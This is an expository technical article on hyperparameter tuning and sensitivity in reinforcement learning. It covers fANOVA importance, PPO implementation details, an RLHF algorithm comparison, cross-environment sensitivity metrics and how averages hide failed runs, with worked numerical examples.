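DEHB's results are harder to explain. Its average on new seeds was 465, so at most about one test run in ten can have done as well as all five tuning runs did. At that rate, five runs in a row would all do that well about once in 100,000 tries, far too rarely to expect from luck in a search over a few hundred configurations. Random search had a similar failure on a simulated ant, where the chosen configurations averaged a return of 6,344 on five tuning seeds and 669 on new ones. Eimer and colleagues attribute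 such gaps to overfitting to the tuning seeds, but something else probably differed between tuning and testing as well.

Every extra seed per configuration leaves fewer configurations to try. A budget of 100 runs covers 100 configurations with one seed each, or 20 with five. Eimer and colleagues recommend at least five tuning seeds, but in all six of their comparisons, tuning on five seeds gave a worse test result than tuning on three. The results varied so much that this difference may mean little. A reasonable compromise is to screen configurations on a few seeds and then retrain the best handful on many new ones, much as McCutcheon and colleagues did for CPR.

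When a paper compares two methods, both need the same tuning budget and must be evaluated on the same kind of seeds. If the new method is scored on the seeds used to tune it and the baseline on fresh seeds, the new method has an unfair advantage.

### How fANOVA divides the variation

A sweep produces a list of configurations and their scores. Functional analysis of variance, or fANOVA, estimates how much of the variation in score comes from each setting. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) presents a fast way to compute these estimates.

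First, fANOVA fits a random forest to the results. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one score per box. The forest can then predict a score, f̂(h), for any configuration h, including those never trained.

Next, it averages out all settings but one. To get the averaged effect of a learning rate of 0.001, it fixes the learning rate at that value and averages the forest's predictions over every combination of the other settings in their ranges. Repeating this for every learning rate gives a curve,

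$$a_i(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_{-i}}\left[\hat f(h_i, h_{-i})\right],$$

where hᵢ is the setting of interest and h₋ᵢ stands for all the others. Because the trees predict a constant score within each box, the program can compute this average from the sizes of the boxes and needs no further sampling.

The importance of the setting is the variance of its curve as a share of the variance of all the predictions:

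$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[a_i(h_i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat f(h)\right]}.$$

A flat curve has no variance, so its setting gets an importance of zero. fANOVA then does the same for pairs of settings and subtracts the variance each setting explains alone, which leaves the interaction between the two.

Take an invented sweep of two settings, with three values each and these predicted scores:

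| Discount factor | Low learning rate | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The row averages are 0, 0 and 50, with a variance of 556. The column averages are 0, 33 and 17, with a variance of 185. The variance of all nine scores is 1,111. As shares of that total, the discount factor has an importance of 50% and the learning rate 17%. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 33%.

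These shares depend on the ranges tested. The discount factor's share would be smaller without the row for 0.8. Similarly, Eimer and colleagues searched PPO's clip range from 0 upward, and at 0, moving away from the old policy can never increase the clipped objective. Part of the clip range's importance in their results may come from values that nobody would choose.

### Importance around one good configuration

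Local parameter importance shows someone with a working configuration which settings are risky to change. In *CAVE*, Biedenkapp, Marben and colleagues modelled it on how people check this by hand, changing one setting at a time around the best configuration to see how much performance suffers. The program holds all the other settings at their best values and computes the variance of the forest's predictions as one setting moves through its range. It then divides each setting's variance by the sum over all settings, so the local scores add up to 100%.

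In the invented sweep, the best configuration has a medium learning rate and a discount factor of 0.99. Varying only the learning rate from there gives scores of 0, 100 and 50, with a variance of 1,667. Varying only the discount factor gives 0, 0 and 100, with a variance of 2,222. The learning rate's local importance is therefore 43%, compared with 17% globally. The global figure is lower because it averages over two rows in which no learning rate works, which flattens the learning rate's curve.

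Lindauer, Marben and colleagues (2019), in *BOAH*, tuned PPO on cart-pole, a simple task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They scored each configuration by the number of epochs PPO needed to solve the task.

| Setting | Global importance (fANOVA) | Local importance |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 19.3% | 38.9% |
| Learning rate | 3.7% | 35.4% |
| Batch size | 15.8% | 21.5% |
| Units in first layer | 1.9% | 0.07% |
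| Units in second layer | 0.4% | 0.01% |

By the local score, the learning rate is almost as important as the discount factor, even though its global score alone might suggest that any value in its range would do.

Part of the gap arises because the five global scores add up to only 41%, with interactions and any settings missing from the table accounting for the rest. Scaling those five up to 100% raises the learning rate's score from 3.7% to 9%, still far below 35.4%, so most of the difference must come from how the learning rate behaves near the best configuration. The sweep may also have affected the global scores. Lindauer and colleagues took their data from a tuning program that concentrates on promising regions, so the forest had fewer results to learn from elsewhere, but fANOVA weights all regions equally.

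Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, criticize fANOVA for needing a large, representative sample and for producing scores that don't show whether to raise or lower a setting. The second problem is easy to fix, because the averaged curve shows the direction even though the variance share does not. Their alternative uses Shapley values, which average a setting's contribution over all combinations of the other settings. They tested it on 164 classification datasets, not on RL.

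Software such as *DeepCAVE* (2025) reports both global and local importance from the same sweep, so there is little reason to compute only one. Neither measure distinguishes a setting that slightly lowers every score from one that makes a few runs fail completely. A later section covers how failed runs distort the scores.

### Code details and clipping

Around 2020, researchers began to ask how much of PPO's success came from its published formula. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) listed nine details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, starting the network from special initial weights and lowering the learning rate during training.

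They first tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of these details on two simulated robots. For each combination they tried a grid of learning rates with five seeds and kept the best. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference. The fourth detail, a clip on the value function's updates, did not stand out.

They then compared PPO with TRPO, an older algorithm that directly limits the KL distance between successive policies. They trained each algorithm with and without the code details, and also trained PPO with the details but without clipping. Each average return below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

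| Algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Engstrom and colleagues measured each effect as the larger of two differences. By this measure, the code details had two to four times as much effect as the choice between PPO and TRPO. TRPO with these details even beat standard PPO on Humanoid.

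They also concluded that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. The results support this on Humanoid and roughly on Hopper, but on Walker2d the unclipped version scored clearly lower. The best policy learning rate for the unclipped version was also five to eight times lower than for standard PPO, so small steps may have partly substituted for clipping. This could help explain why Schulman and colleagues got such a poor result without clipping, if their learning rate suited only the clipped version.

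Even with clipping, the probability ratio often went outside the clip range. Clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch, so the learning rate determines how far that update moves the policy. The clip range and learning rate therefore need to be tuned together.

### More than 50 choices in on-policy RL

Andrychowicz and colleagues studied the same kind of detail on a much larger scale, training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sampled eight groups of choices around a configuration close to standard PPO.

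| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Very strong effect, with 0.0003 good on all five robots |
| Discount factor | Very strong effect, with 0.99 a reasonable start |
| Initial policy | Smaller weights in the last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66% |
| Observation normalisation | Crucial on every robot except Hopper |
| Value normalisation | Crucial on two robots, harmful on Walker2d |
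| Clip range | 0.2 and 0.3 reasonable everywhere, 0.1 or 0.5 better on some robots |
| Entropy bonus | No clear benefit except on half cheetah |
| Falling learning rate | Small gains, except for 15% on Ant |

These results confirm that the choice of initial weights matters, which papers rarely mentioned. They give less support to lowering the learning rate during training, which Andrychowicz and colleagues consider secondary. The same researchers also found that clipping the value function's updates hurts performance.

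The two studies seem to disagree about restricting policy updates. In the larger one, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the ordinary policy gradient did worse on every robot than methods that limit how far the policy moves from the one that collected the data. The scoring method may explain some of the disagreement. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged the return over all of training, which rewards fast learning, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' unclipped PPO relied on a low learning rate, which tends to make learning slow.

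The scoring also hides failures. Each configuration's score was the median of three seeds. If a configuration fails in 20% of runs, at least two of its three seeds will fail only about 10% of the time, so the median usually comes from a successful run. The researchers compared values by the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what the best of 20 random configurations would achieve. This is a sensible way to find the values a well-tuned agent needs, but it cannot show which values make collapse less likely. The entropy weight, for example, might affect the risk of collapse even though it did little for the top scores.

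### Later sweeps on seeds and timing

In 2023, Eimer and colleagues examined whether the same settings matter in every environment. Using fANOVA, they found that one or two settings dominated in each environment, but which ones varied. For PPO, the most important setting was the learning rate on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum, and λ, from generalised advantage estimation, on a small grid-world task. A ranking from one environment is therefore a weak guide to the ranking in another. The next section covers a study of 160,000 runs on how well a configuration transfers.

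The settings showed few complicated interactions on Acrobot and Pendulum, and performance mostly changed gradually as a setting changed. This suggests that ordinary tuning tools should work in RL, and they often did. On three simulated robots, DEHB with a budget of 64 runs had higher average returns on new seeds than the published configurations. On three video games, where the published configurations came from 810 tuning runs, DEHB beat them on one game and had lower averages on the other two, though within the noise. Random seeds made tuning difficult because some individual runs crashed under configurations that were good on average, and some mediocre configurations produced an outstanding run. A search with one seed per configuration can easily pick one of those mediocre configurations.

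Mohan and colleagues examined how the best settings change during training. They trained PPO on a two-legged walking robot, SAC on Hopper and DQN on cart-pole. For each algorithm, they sampled 128 configurations of three settings and ran each with five seeds. They divided training into three or four phases. At the end of each phase, they picked one policy based on how well its run would finish, and trained all 128 configurations from it in the next phase.

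The region of good settings moved from phase to phase, including for PPO, which had only one such region. A learning rate that works well at the start may therefore not suit the policy later. This supports schedules that change settings during a run, but it doesn't show how much a schedule would improve on a good fixed value. The PPO runs also lasted only 150,000 steps, which is early in training for a task like this.

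Mohan and colleagues also tested whether each configuration's returns formed one cluster or several. In PPO's last phase, 80% of configurations had returns in more than one cluster, and only 9% clearly had one. For most configurations, the average return may therefore describe few of the runs. Five seeds per configuration are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests that the smooth averages in Eimer and colleagues' sweeps can hide very different individual runs.

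### A comparison of seventeen RLHF algorithms

Training language models takes too much compute for sweeps of 250,000 runs. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of RLHF algorithms so far, covering seventeen algorithms and more than 3,500 runs. Every run started from Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and give helpful and harmless answers.

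The grid for each algorithm had three settings with three values each, or 27 configurations per task. The first two settings were always the learning rate (0.0000001, 0.000001 or 0.00001) and the KL coefficient (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). For PPO the third was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, and for GRPO it was the group size.

The researchers first picked the best runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference text. They then ranked the algorithms by win rate, the share of 200 prompts on which a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge rated the trained model's answer above the answer from the model before RL. The table shows seven of the algorithms.

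| Algorithm | How it learns | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Compares answers within a group | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Ordinary policy gradient with a value estimate | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | Trains directly on preferred and rejected answers | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | A variant of DPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best of several answers | 68% | 58% |
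| PPO | Clipped policy gradient | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | Learns the value of each token | 35% | 42% |

With 200 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the top few are too close to rank. PPO is clearly behind GRPO on summaries, and the gap on the other task is borderline. The judge, whose accuracy Spangher and colleagues put at only 70%, adds more uncertainty.

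The sweep itself is a larger problem. The best learning rate was often the lowest in the grid, and for GRPO it was the lowest on every task. Lower rates might have done better and changed the ranking of the algorithms. The stated grids also account for only about 1,400 of the runs, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds per configuration, so readers can't tell how much an algorithm's rank depends on a lucky run or how often its best configuration fails.

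Some runs failed. The paper includes one summary made up of a single repeated word fragment, and it warns that such collapsed outputs sometimes earned artificially high rewards. Ranking by a separate judge guards against this better than ranking by reward would, but the win rate of one selected run doesn't show how many runs collapsed.

PPO's low position also depends on which settings the sweep left out. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, on both dialogue and programming problems. It attributed PPO's best results to normalising the advantages, using large batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The three settings that Spangher and colleagues varied for PPO included none of these. Normalising advantages had made little difference in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, so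 a setting that matters little in one kind of RL may be important in another.

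## Measuring how well one configuration carries across environments

Someone starting a new task often wants to reuse a configuration that worked on an old one. Importance scores from fANOVA are little help with this because they describe a single environment. A hyperparameter can have a huge effect in every environment and never need retuning if the same value is always best. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the effect of reuse directly by defining an algorithm's sensitivity as the performance it loses when one configuration has to be used in every environment.

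### Calculating sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues first train the algorithm with every configuration in every environment. They score each run by its average return over all of training, then average the scores over seeds.

Returns from different environments are on different scales. A good PPO configuration averages about 2,300 on half cheetah, for example, but only about 35 on Swimmer, another simulated robot. The next step therefore rescales the result p(e, h) of configuration h in environment e:

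$$\Gamma(e,h) = \frac{p(e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}.$$

Here p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment, across every algorithm compared. A score of 0 matches the 5th percentile and a score of 1 matches the 95th, so a few results fall below 0 or above 1. Using the lowest and highest results instead would let a single extreme configuration set the scale.

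Sensitivity is the difference between two averages of these scores:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h).$$

The first term picks the best configuration separately in each of the |ℰ| environments and averages their scores. The second term picks the one configuration with the best average. Take two environments and three configurations:

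| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Tuning separately for each environment selects A in the first and B in the second, for an average score of 0.85. The best single configuration for both is C, which averages 0.65 although it is not the best in either environment. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20.

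An algorithm that scores 0.1 with every configuration in every environment has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is not always a good sign. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, therefore divide sensitivity by the tuned score, which gives 24% in the example. They trained about 27,000 agents on 14 tasks. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, PPO lost 38% of its tuned score when one configuration was used for all of them. SAC lost 17.5%, and the best of six SAC variants lost 14%. PPO's loss may be partly due to the hyperparameter search, which Kleuker and colleagues centred on a configuration tuned for SAC.

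Calculating sensitivity also requires results from every environment to choose the shared configuration, and a truly new task has none yet. In the example, tuning only on the first environment would select A, which scores 0.3 on the second. Tuning only on the second would select B, which scores 0.4 on the first. The average is 0.35, compared with 0.65 for the shared configuration. Kleuker and colleagues also ran this test, choosing each task's configuration from the results on all the other tasks. On the continuous tasks, PPO lost more than half of its tuned score, while the best SAC variant kept about 75%.

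### Performance against sensitivity in 4.3 million PPO runs

Adkins and colleagues used their metric to test a common belief about normalisation. The size of PPO's advantages depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between environments. Normalising the advantages should therefore let the same learning rate and entropy weight work in more places. (A later section covers normalising the rewards themselves.)

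They compared plain PPO with six variants, each of which normalised one quantity. They tested five values for each of four settings (λ, the entropy weight, and the learning rates of the policy and value networks), giving 625 configurations. They trained each algorithm with every configuration for 3 million steps, using 200 seeds on each of five simulated robots in Brax (ant, half cheetah, hopper, swimmer and walker), for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

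They plot each variant's tuned score against its sensitivity, with plain PPO at the centre. They call this the performance-sensitivity plane and divide it into five regions, one for each row of the table.

| Tuned score | Sensitivity | Score of the best single configuration | Variants of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | None |
| Higher | Higher, but by less | Higher | Advantages normalised within each minibatch |
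| Lower | Lower, and by more | Higher | None clearly |
| Higher | Higher, and by more | Lower | Advantages scaled by percentiles, in two versions |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | Value targets compressed with a logarithm |

The third column follows from the definition of sensitivity, which is the tuned score minus the score of the best single configuration. If sensitivity rises more than the tuned score does, the score of the best single configuration must fall. For example, if a change raises the tuned score from 0.85 to 0.90 and sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.30, the score of the best single configuration falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

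All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both performance and sensitivity. Normalising within each minibatch subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. It improved performance even when all the robots shared one configuration. Percentile scaling divides the advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. It comes from DreamerV3, an RL algorithm whose normalisation methods were meant to reduce the need for tuning. In this experiment, percentile scaling improved performance only when PPO was retuned for each robot, and it lowered performance when the robots shared one configuration.

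Compressing the value targets lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly. Adkins and colleagues point out that rewards on these five robots may not vary enough in size for compression to help. Normalising the observations barely changed performance. It may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

### How many settings need retuning

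Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity when one needs a single setting retuned and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues distinguish them by effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of settings that someone must retune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. All other settings stay at their values in the best single configuration. Writing R for the set of retuned settings,

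$$d = \min\left\{\,|R| \;:\; \text{score when retuning only } R \;\geq\; 0.95 \times \text{fully tuned score}\right\}.$$

In the worked example, the fully tuned score is 0.85, so the threshold is about 0.81. If A and B differ from C only in the learning rate, retuning the learning rate recovers the full 0.85, and the dimensionality is 1. If B also differs from C in its entropy weight, retuning the learning rate alone gives A in the first environment but leaves C in the second. The average is then 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the dimensionality is 2.

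In the experiment, some variants gained almost nothing from retuning a fourth setting, while others improved almost steadily with each additional setting retuned. Scaling advantages by percentiles increased the number of settings that needed retuning. When only a few settings were retuned, the version with a lower limit on the scaling factor did better than the version without one, even though both fell in the same region of the plane. The measure covers only the four settings in the grid, while Adkins and colleagues count 24 in PPO, excluding those for the network's architecture.

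For plain PPO, λ was the most useful setting to retune, followed by the entropy weight, the value network's learning rate, and lastly the policy's learning rate. A setting may seldom need retuning even though a bad value does serious harm. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the learning rate had a very strong effect, but that 0.0003 worked well on all five of their robots.

### What happens to runs that diverge

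Some configurations near the ends of the grid diverged numerically. Adkins and colleagues excluded any configuration that diverged in more than 10% of its runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. With 200 seeds, a configuration could therefore diverge in 20 runs without those runs affecting its score, but it would be excluded if it diverged in 21.

This rule can hide the risk of divergence, as the worked example shows. Suppose C diverges in exactly 10% of its runs in both environments, and its scores of 0.7 and 0.6 come from the other 90%. If the diverged runs counted as zero, C would score 0.63 and 0.54, an average of 0.585. A and B, at 0.60, would be better choices, and the sensitivity would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. Under the exclusion rule, C still looks like the best configuration to share. A 10% chance of divergence may matter more than a small difference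 in score to someone who can do only one large run.

Excluding a configuration for diverging too often can make an algorithm look easier to tune. If A diverges in 11% of its runs, the rule removes it. The best remaining scores are 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.75, and the best single configuration is still C at 0.65, so the sensitivity falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The tuned score also falls, so the decline in performance is visible on the plane, but its cause, divergence, is not.

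Runs that collapse without diverging numerically are still included in the averages, which can hide the collapse. A run that performs well for 90% of training and then drops to zero loses only about a tenth of its average return. Adkins and colleagues repeated the analysis with the return at the end of training, which would expose such a run, but found the results too noisy to interpret and gave collapsing runs as one reason. Counting the collapsed runs separately for each configuration would make some of that noise informative.

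### Environments, grids and scales

A sensitivity score applies only to the environments compared. Adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well can make an algorithm look less sensitive, although the rescaling partly counteracts this. Adkins and colleagues checked their results by leaving out one robot at a time, and the variants mostly stayed in the same regions. That is reassuring about these five robots, but they are fairly similar. The researchers were surprised to find so much sensitivity among them.

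The measured sensitivity also depends on the grid. If a finer grid in the worked example had included a fourth configuration scoring 0.85 and 0.75, the best single configuration would average 0.80, and the sensitivity would be only 0.05. The PPO grid may have similarly missed a configuration that works on all five robots. Its learning rates were ten times apart, so it included 0.0001 and 0.001 but not 0.0003. Its largest λ was 0.9, below the usual default of 0.95.

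Changing the scale can change which configuration looks best. Suppose adding a much stronger algorithm to the comparison doubles the range of results in the second environment, which halves the scores of A, B and C there. A now has the best average, 0.525, and the sensitivity drops to 0.125, even though the performance of all three configurations is unchanged.

Using too few seeds tends to inflate the measured sensitivity. The best result in each environment is partly luck, and averaging one configuration over several environments cancels some of that luck. The first term of the formula would therefore usually be larger than the second even if the settings had no effect. This is a minor problem with 200 seeds but could be a large one with three.

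### Testing one shared configuration

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, report only how well an algorithm does with one shared configuration. In the worked example, that is the 0.65 and not the gap of 0.20. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration in every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
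2. Replace each result with the share of all results in that environment that it beats.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that configuration again in every environment with many new seeds.

The last step is affordable because only one configuration needs the extra runs.

Patterson and colleagues tested the procedure on six small control tasks with four algorithms. Two were versions of DQN, which uses a neural network to learn the value of each action, and two used simpler function approximation. They first ran every configuration 250 times to find the true ranking of the algorithms, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three tuning seeds and a shared configuration, the overall ranking was correct in every simulated paper. Tuning separately for each task with three seeds gave the wrong ranking 47% of the time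 on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World, a small grid with a cliff to avoid. With 30 seeds, the ranking on Acrobot was still wrong 22% of the time. The difference is partly because an overall ranking across six tasks is easier to get right than a ranking on one. With few tuning seeds, the shared procedure's conclusions about individual tasks were also less consistent.

DeepQ, a version of DQN trained on an unclipped squared error, looked reliable on every task when Patterson and colleagues tuned it for each one, but with its best shared configuration it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The configuration with the highest average sacrificed performance on those two tasks, so anyone who uses such an average needs to check each environment separately. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends avoiding aggregate results because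 the effect of settings on rankings varies so much between environments.

An average within one environment can mislead in the same way. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on cart-pole with a standard configuration. About 70% of the runs had returns around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so few runs were close to the average of about 90.

The best learning rate for DQN on cart-pole depended on whether the aim was a high average or few failures. A rate of 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, gave the best average. Half that rate gave the best of the good runs, and four times that rate, about 0.008, did most to avoid very bad runs. On Puddle World, a small navigation task, returns always formed two clusters, around −600 and −200. Smaller learning rates raised the average mainly by moving more runs into the better cluster, and they did not improve the best runs.

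Researchers often save computation by tuning on a few environments and using the chosen hyperparameters on the rest. Patterson and colleagues simulated this by tuning on two of their six tasks. Even with 100 runs per configuration, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely with the choice of tuning tasks, and DQN often did worse than random on Lunar Lander.

*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) found similar problems in mini-games based on Agar.io, in which a cell grows by eating pellets. PPO often failed with settings tuned on a different mini-game, while DQN performed only slightly worse. SAC sometimes did better with settings from another mini-game than with those tuned on the same one. Tuning on the same mini-game should have found settings at least as good, so this result probably reflects the small number of seeds, three per configuration.

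### Which settings to retune for a new game

In 2019, researchers showed that retuning can reverse a comparison between algorithms. SimPLe, a new algorithm, had beaten Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on Atari games with only 100,000 actions of experience. Rainbow's settings came from a benchmark with far more data. When researchers carefully retuned Rainbow for the smaller amount, it beat SimPLe. The retuned version is called Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER).

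Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how well individual settings carry over. They trained DER and a related agent, DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games, varying 12 kinds of settings with five seeds each, for a total of about 108,000 runs. Both agents are value-based, meaning they estimate how much return to expect from each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate.

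The THC score measures how much the ranking of a hyperparameter's values changes between situations. It is the difference between each value's highest and lowest rank, divided by the largest possible difference and averaged over the values. Suppose three batch sizes rank first, second and third in one game and third, second and first in another. Their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2 places out of a possible 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the order had stayed the same, the score would have been zero. Values whose results overlap share an average rank, which reduces the effect of noise.

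Obando-Ceron and colleagues call hyperparameters with high scores important, but this differs from importance in fANOVA, because even a hyperparameter with a large effect scores zero if its values always rank in the same order. The score also doesn't measure how much the return changes between values, so a high score is a reason to check a hyperparameter again but doesn't mean that the old value will fail.

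Good settings mostly carried over between the two agents, with scores below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over from 100,000 actions to 10 million. When the amount of experience changed, the settings that most needed retuning were the number of steps between updates and, surprisingly, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that mainly exists to prevent division by very small numbers. Settings carried over least well between games. For example, the best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher.

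Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will ever perform strongly in every environment. Their results support this for two closely related agents on Atari games, but not for RL in general. The change with the amount of data is of more immediate use, because it suggests that settings tuned on short runs may not suit a long one, even on the same task.

### Better defaults for offline learning

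A default configuration is useful if it works reasonably well in most environments, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tested how good such defaults can be. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of robot control, navigation and Atari games. All the training was offline, so the policies learned from fixed datasets and never collected their own experience. Offline learning has no feedback loop between policy and data, so the results may not apply to hyperparameters that matter because of that loop.

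For most algorithms, one to three settings had most of the measured influence, but these settings often differed between datasets. On Atari, the learning rate was the most influential setting for all five algorithms tested. In continuous control, the most influential setting was the discount factor for one algorithm, network size for another and penalty strength for a third. For ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate had the most influence overall, but on several datasets the number of actions to carry out before predicting again mattered more.

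Omi and colleagues measured a setting's influence by how consistently the score rose or fell as the setting increased. This misses settings whose best value is in the middle of the range. If a learning rate fails when it is either too low or too high, the two effects can cancel out and make it seem unimportant. Their evidence that a few settings have most of the influence is also a little weaker than it looks. For VQ-BeT, an algorithm with 12 tuned settings, the top three had 74.5% of the total influence, which Omi and colleagues compare with the 25% they would have if all 12 were equally influential. But even if no setting had any effect, the three largest of the 12 correlations would make up about half of the total by chance.

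They also checked whether extreme values had affected the rankings by making runs diverge. The top setting for each algorithm stayed the same after they removed 10% and then 25% of the runs at the edges of the ranges. Extreme values are therefore unlikely to explain the rankings, though runs can also fail in the middle of a range.

To build a default, Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of configurations from each environment and took the median value of each setting. They then tested the defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments not used to choose them. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for the policy that produced the dataset, and each average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

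| Configuration | Average score | Average shortfall below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing library default | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| New default | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned for each dataset | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The new defaults achieved half the gain from full tuning without any training runs on the new environment. The average score could hide complete failures in the lowest quarter, but the shortfall includes every case. It fell by 0.14, also half the 0.28 reduction from full tuning.

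Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 configurations when there is enough compute for further tuning. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset they examined, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. These results support screening many configurations on a few seeds, then retraining the best ones on more.

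## Finding the settings that cause failure rather than lower scores

An average score can fall because every run does slightly worse or because some runs fail completely, and fANOVA's ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

In a hypothetical RLHF sweep, the learning rate and the KL coefficient β each take a low and a high value. Runs fail only when the learning rate is high and β is low, and 60% of the runs with those settings fail. Failed runs score 0. Other runs score 100 at the low learning rate and 104 at the high one, regardless of β. The table gives the average score for each combination of settings.

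| Learning rate | Low β | High β |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 100 |
| High | 41.6 | 104 |

The averages for the two learning rates are 100 and 72.8, with a variance of 185. The averages for the two values of β are 70.8 and 102, with a variance of 243. The variance of all four cells is 672, so the learning rate has an importance of 28%, β has 36%, and their interaction accounts for the other 36%.

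These shares correctly point to both settings, but they don't show that β has no effect on a surviving run. The shares would be the same if every run in the risky cell scored exactly 41.6. A new seed would then never help, whereas in the original example four runs in ten reach 104.

### How common summaries hide failures

Researchers often drop failed runs, because a run with an undefined loss has no score to average. In this example, dropping them leaves the risky cell with a score of 104. The learning rate then has 100% of the importance and β has none, so a reader would pick the high learning rate and any β. If they picked the low β, six runs in ten would fail. Adkins and colleagues' rule for diverged runs can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

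A median does not reflect failures if fewer than half the runs fail. With many runs and a failure rate of 60%, the median in the risky cell is 0, and the shares are close to those from the averages. At a failure rate of 40%, the median would be 104 and the failures would not show up in the ranking. With only three seeds, the median would be 104 by chance about 35% of the time, even at a failure rate of 60%.

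Reporting only the best seed is worse, because there is a 92% chance that at least one of five runs in the risky cell survives, and if one does, the cell looks perfect.

| Summary of each cell | Score of the risky cell | Learning rate | β | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, failures scored 0 | 41.6 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Average, failures dropped | 104 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of many runs | 0 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
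| Best of five runs (usual result) | 104 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Using few seeds can also hide bad runs, even when nobody selects which seeds to report. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on Lunar Lander with a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, the returns had a long tail of bad runs. They point out that someone using three seeds would most likely report the average of the good runs and miss the instability.

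### When a few extreme scores swamp the rest

Including the failures means giving them a score, and the score chosen affects the ranking. In the example, scoring a failure as 50 instead of 0 gives shares of 22%, 39% and 39%. With an extremely low score, all three shares approach 33%, and the four-point difference between the learning rates has a negligible effect on them.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran into this problem in supervised learning. They trained a small network on four regression datasets with all 62,208 combinations of nine settings, using four seeds each. Because they had results for the whole grid, they could calculate the fANOVA shares without a random forest. The learning rate had the largest share, but every setting's share was very small. They attribute the small shares to a few extremely high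 errors, which occurred only for a few combinations of several settings.

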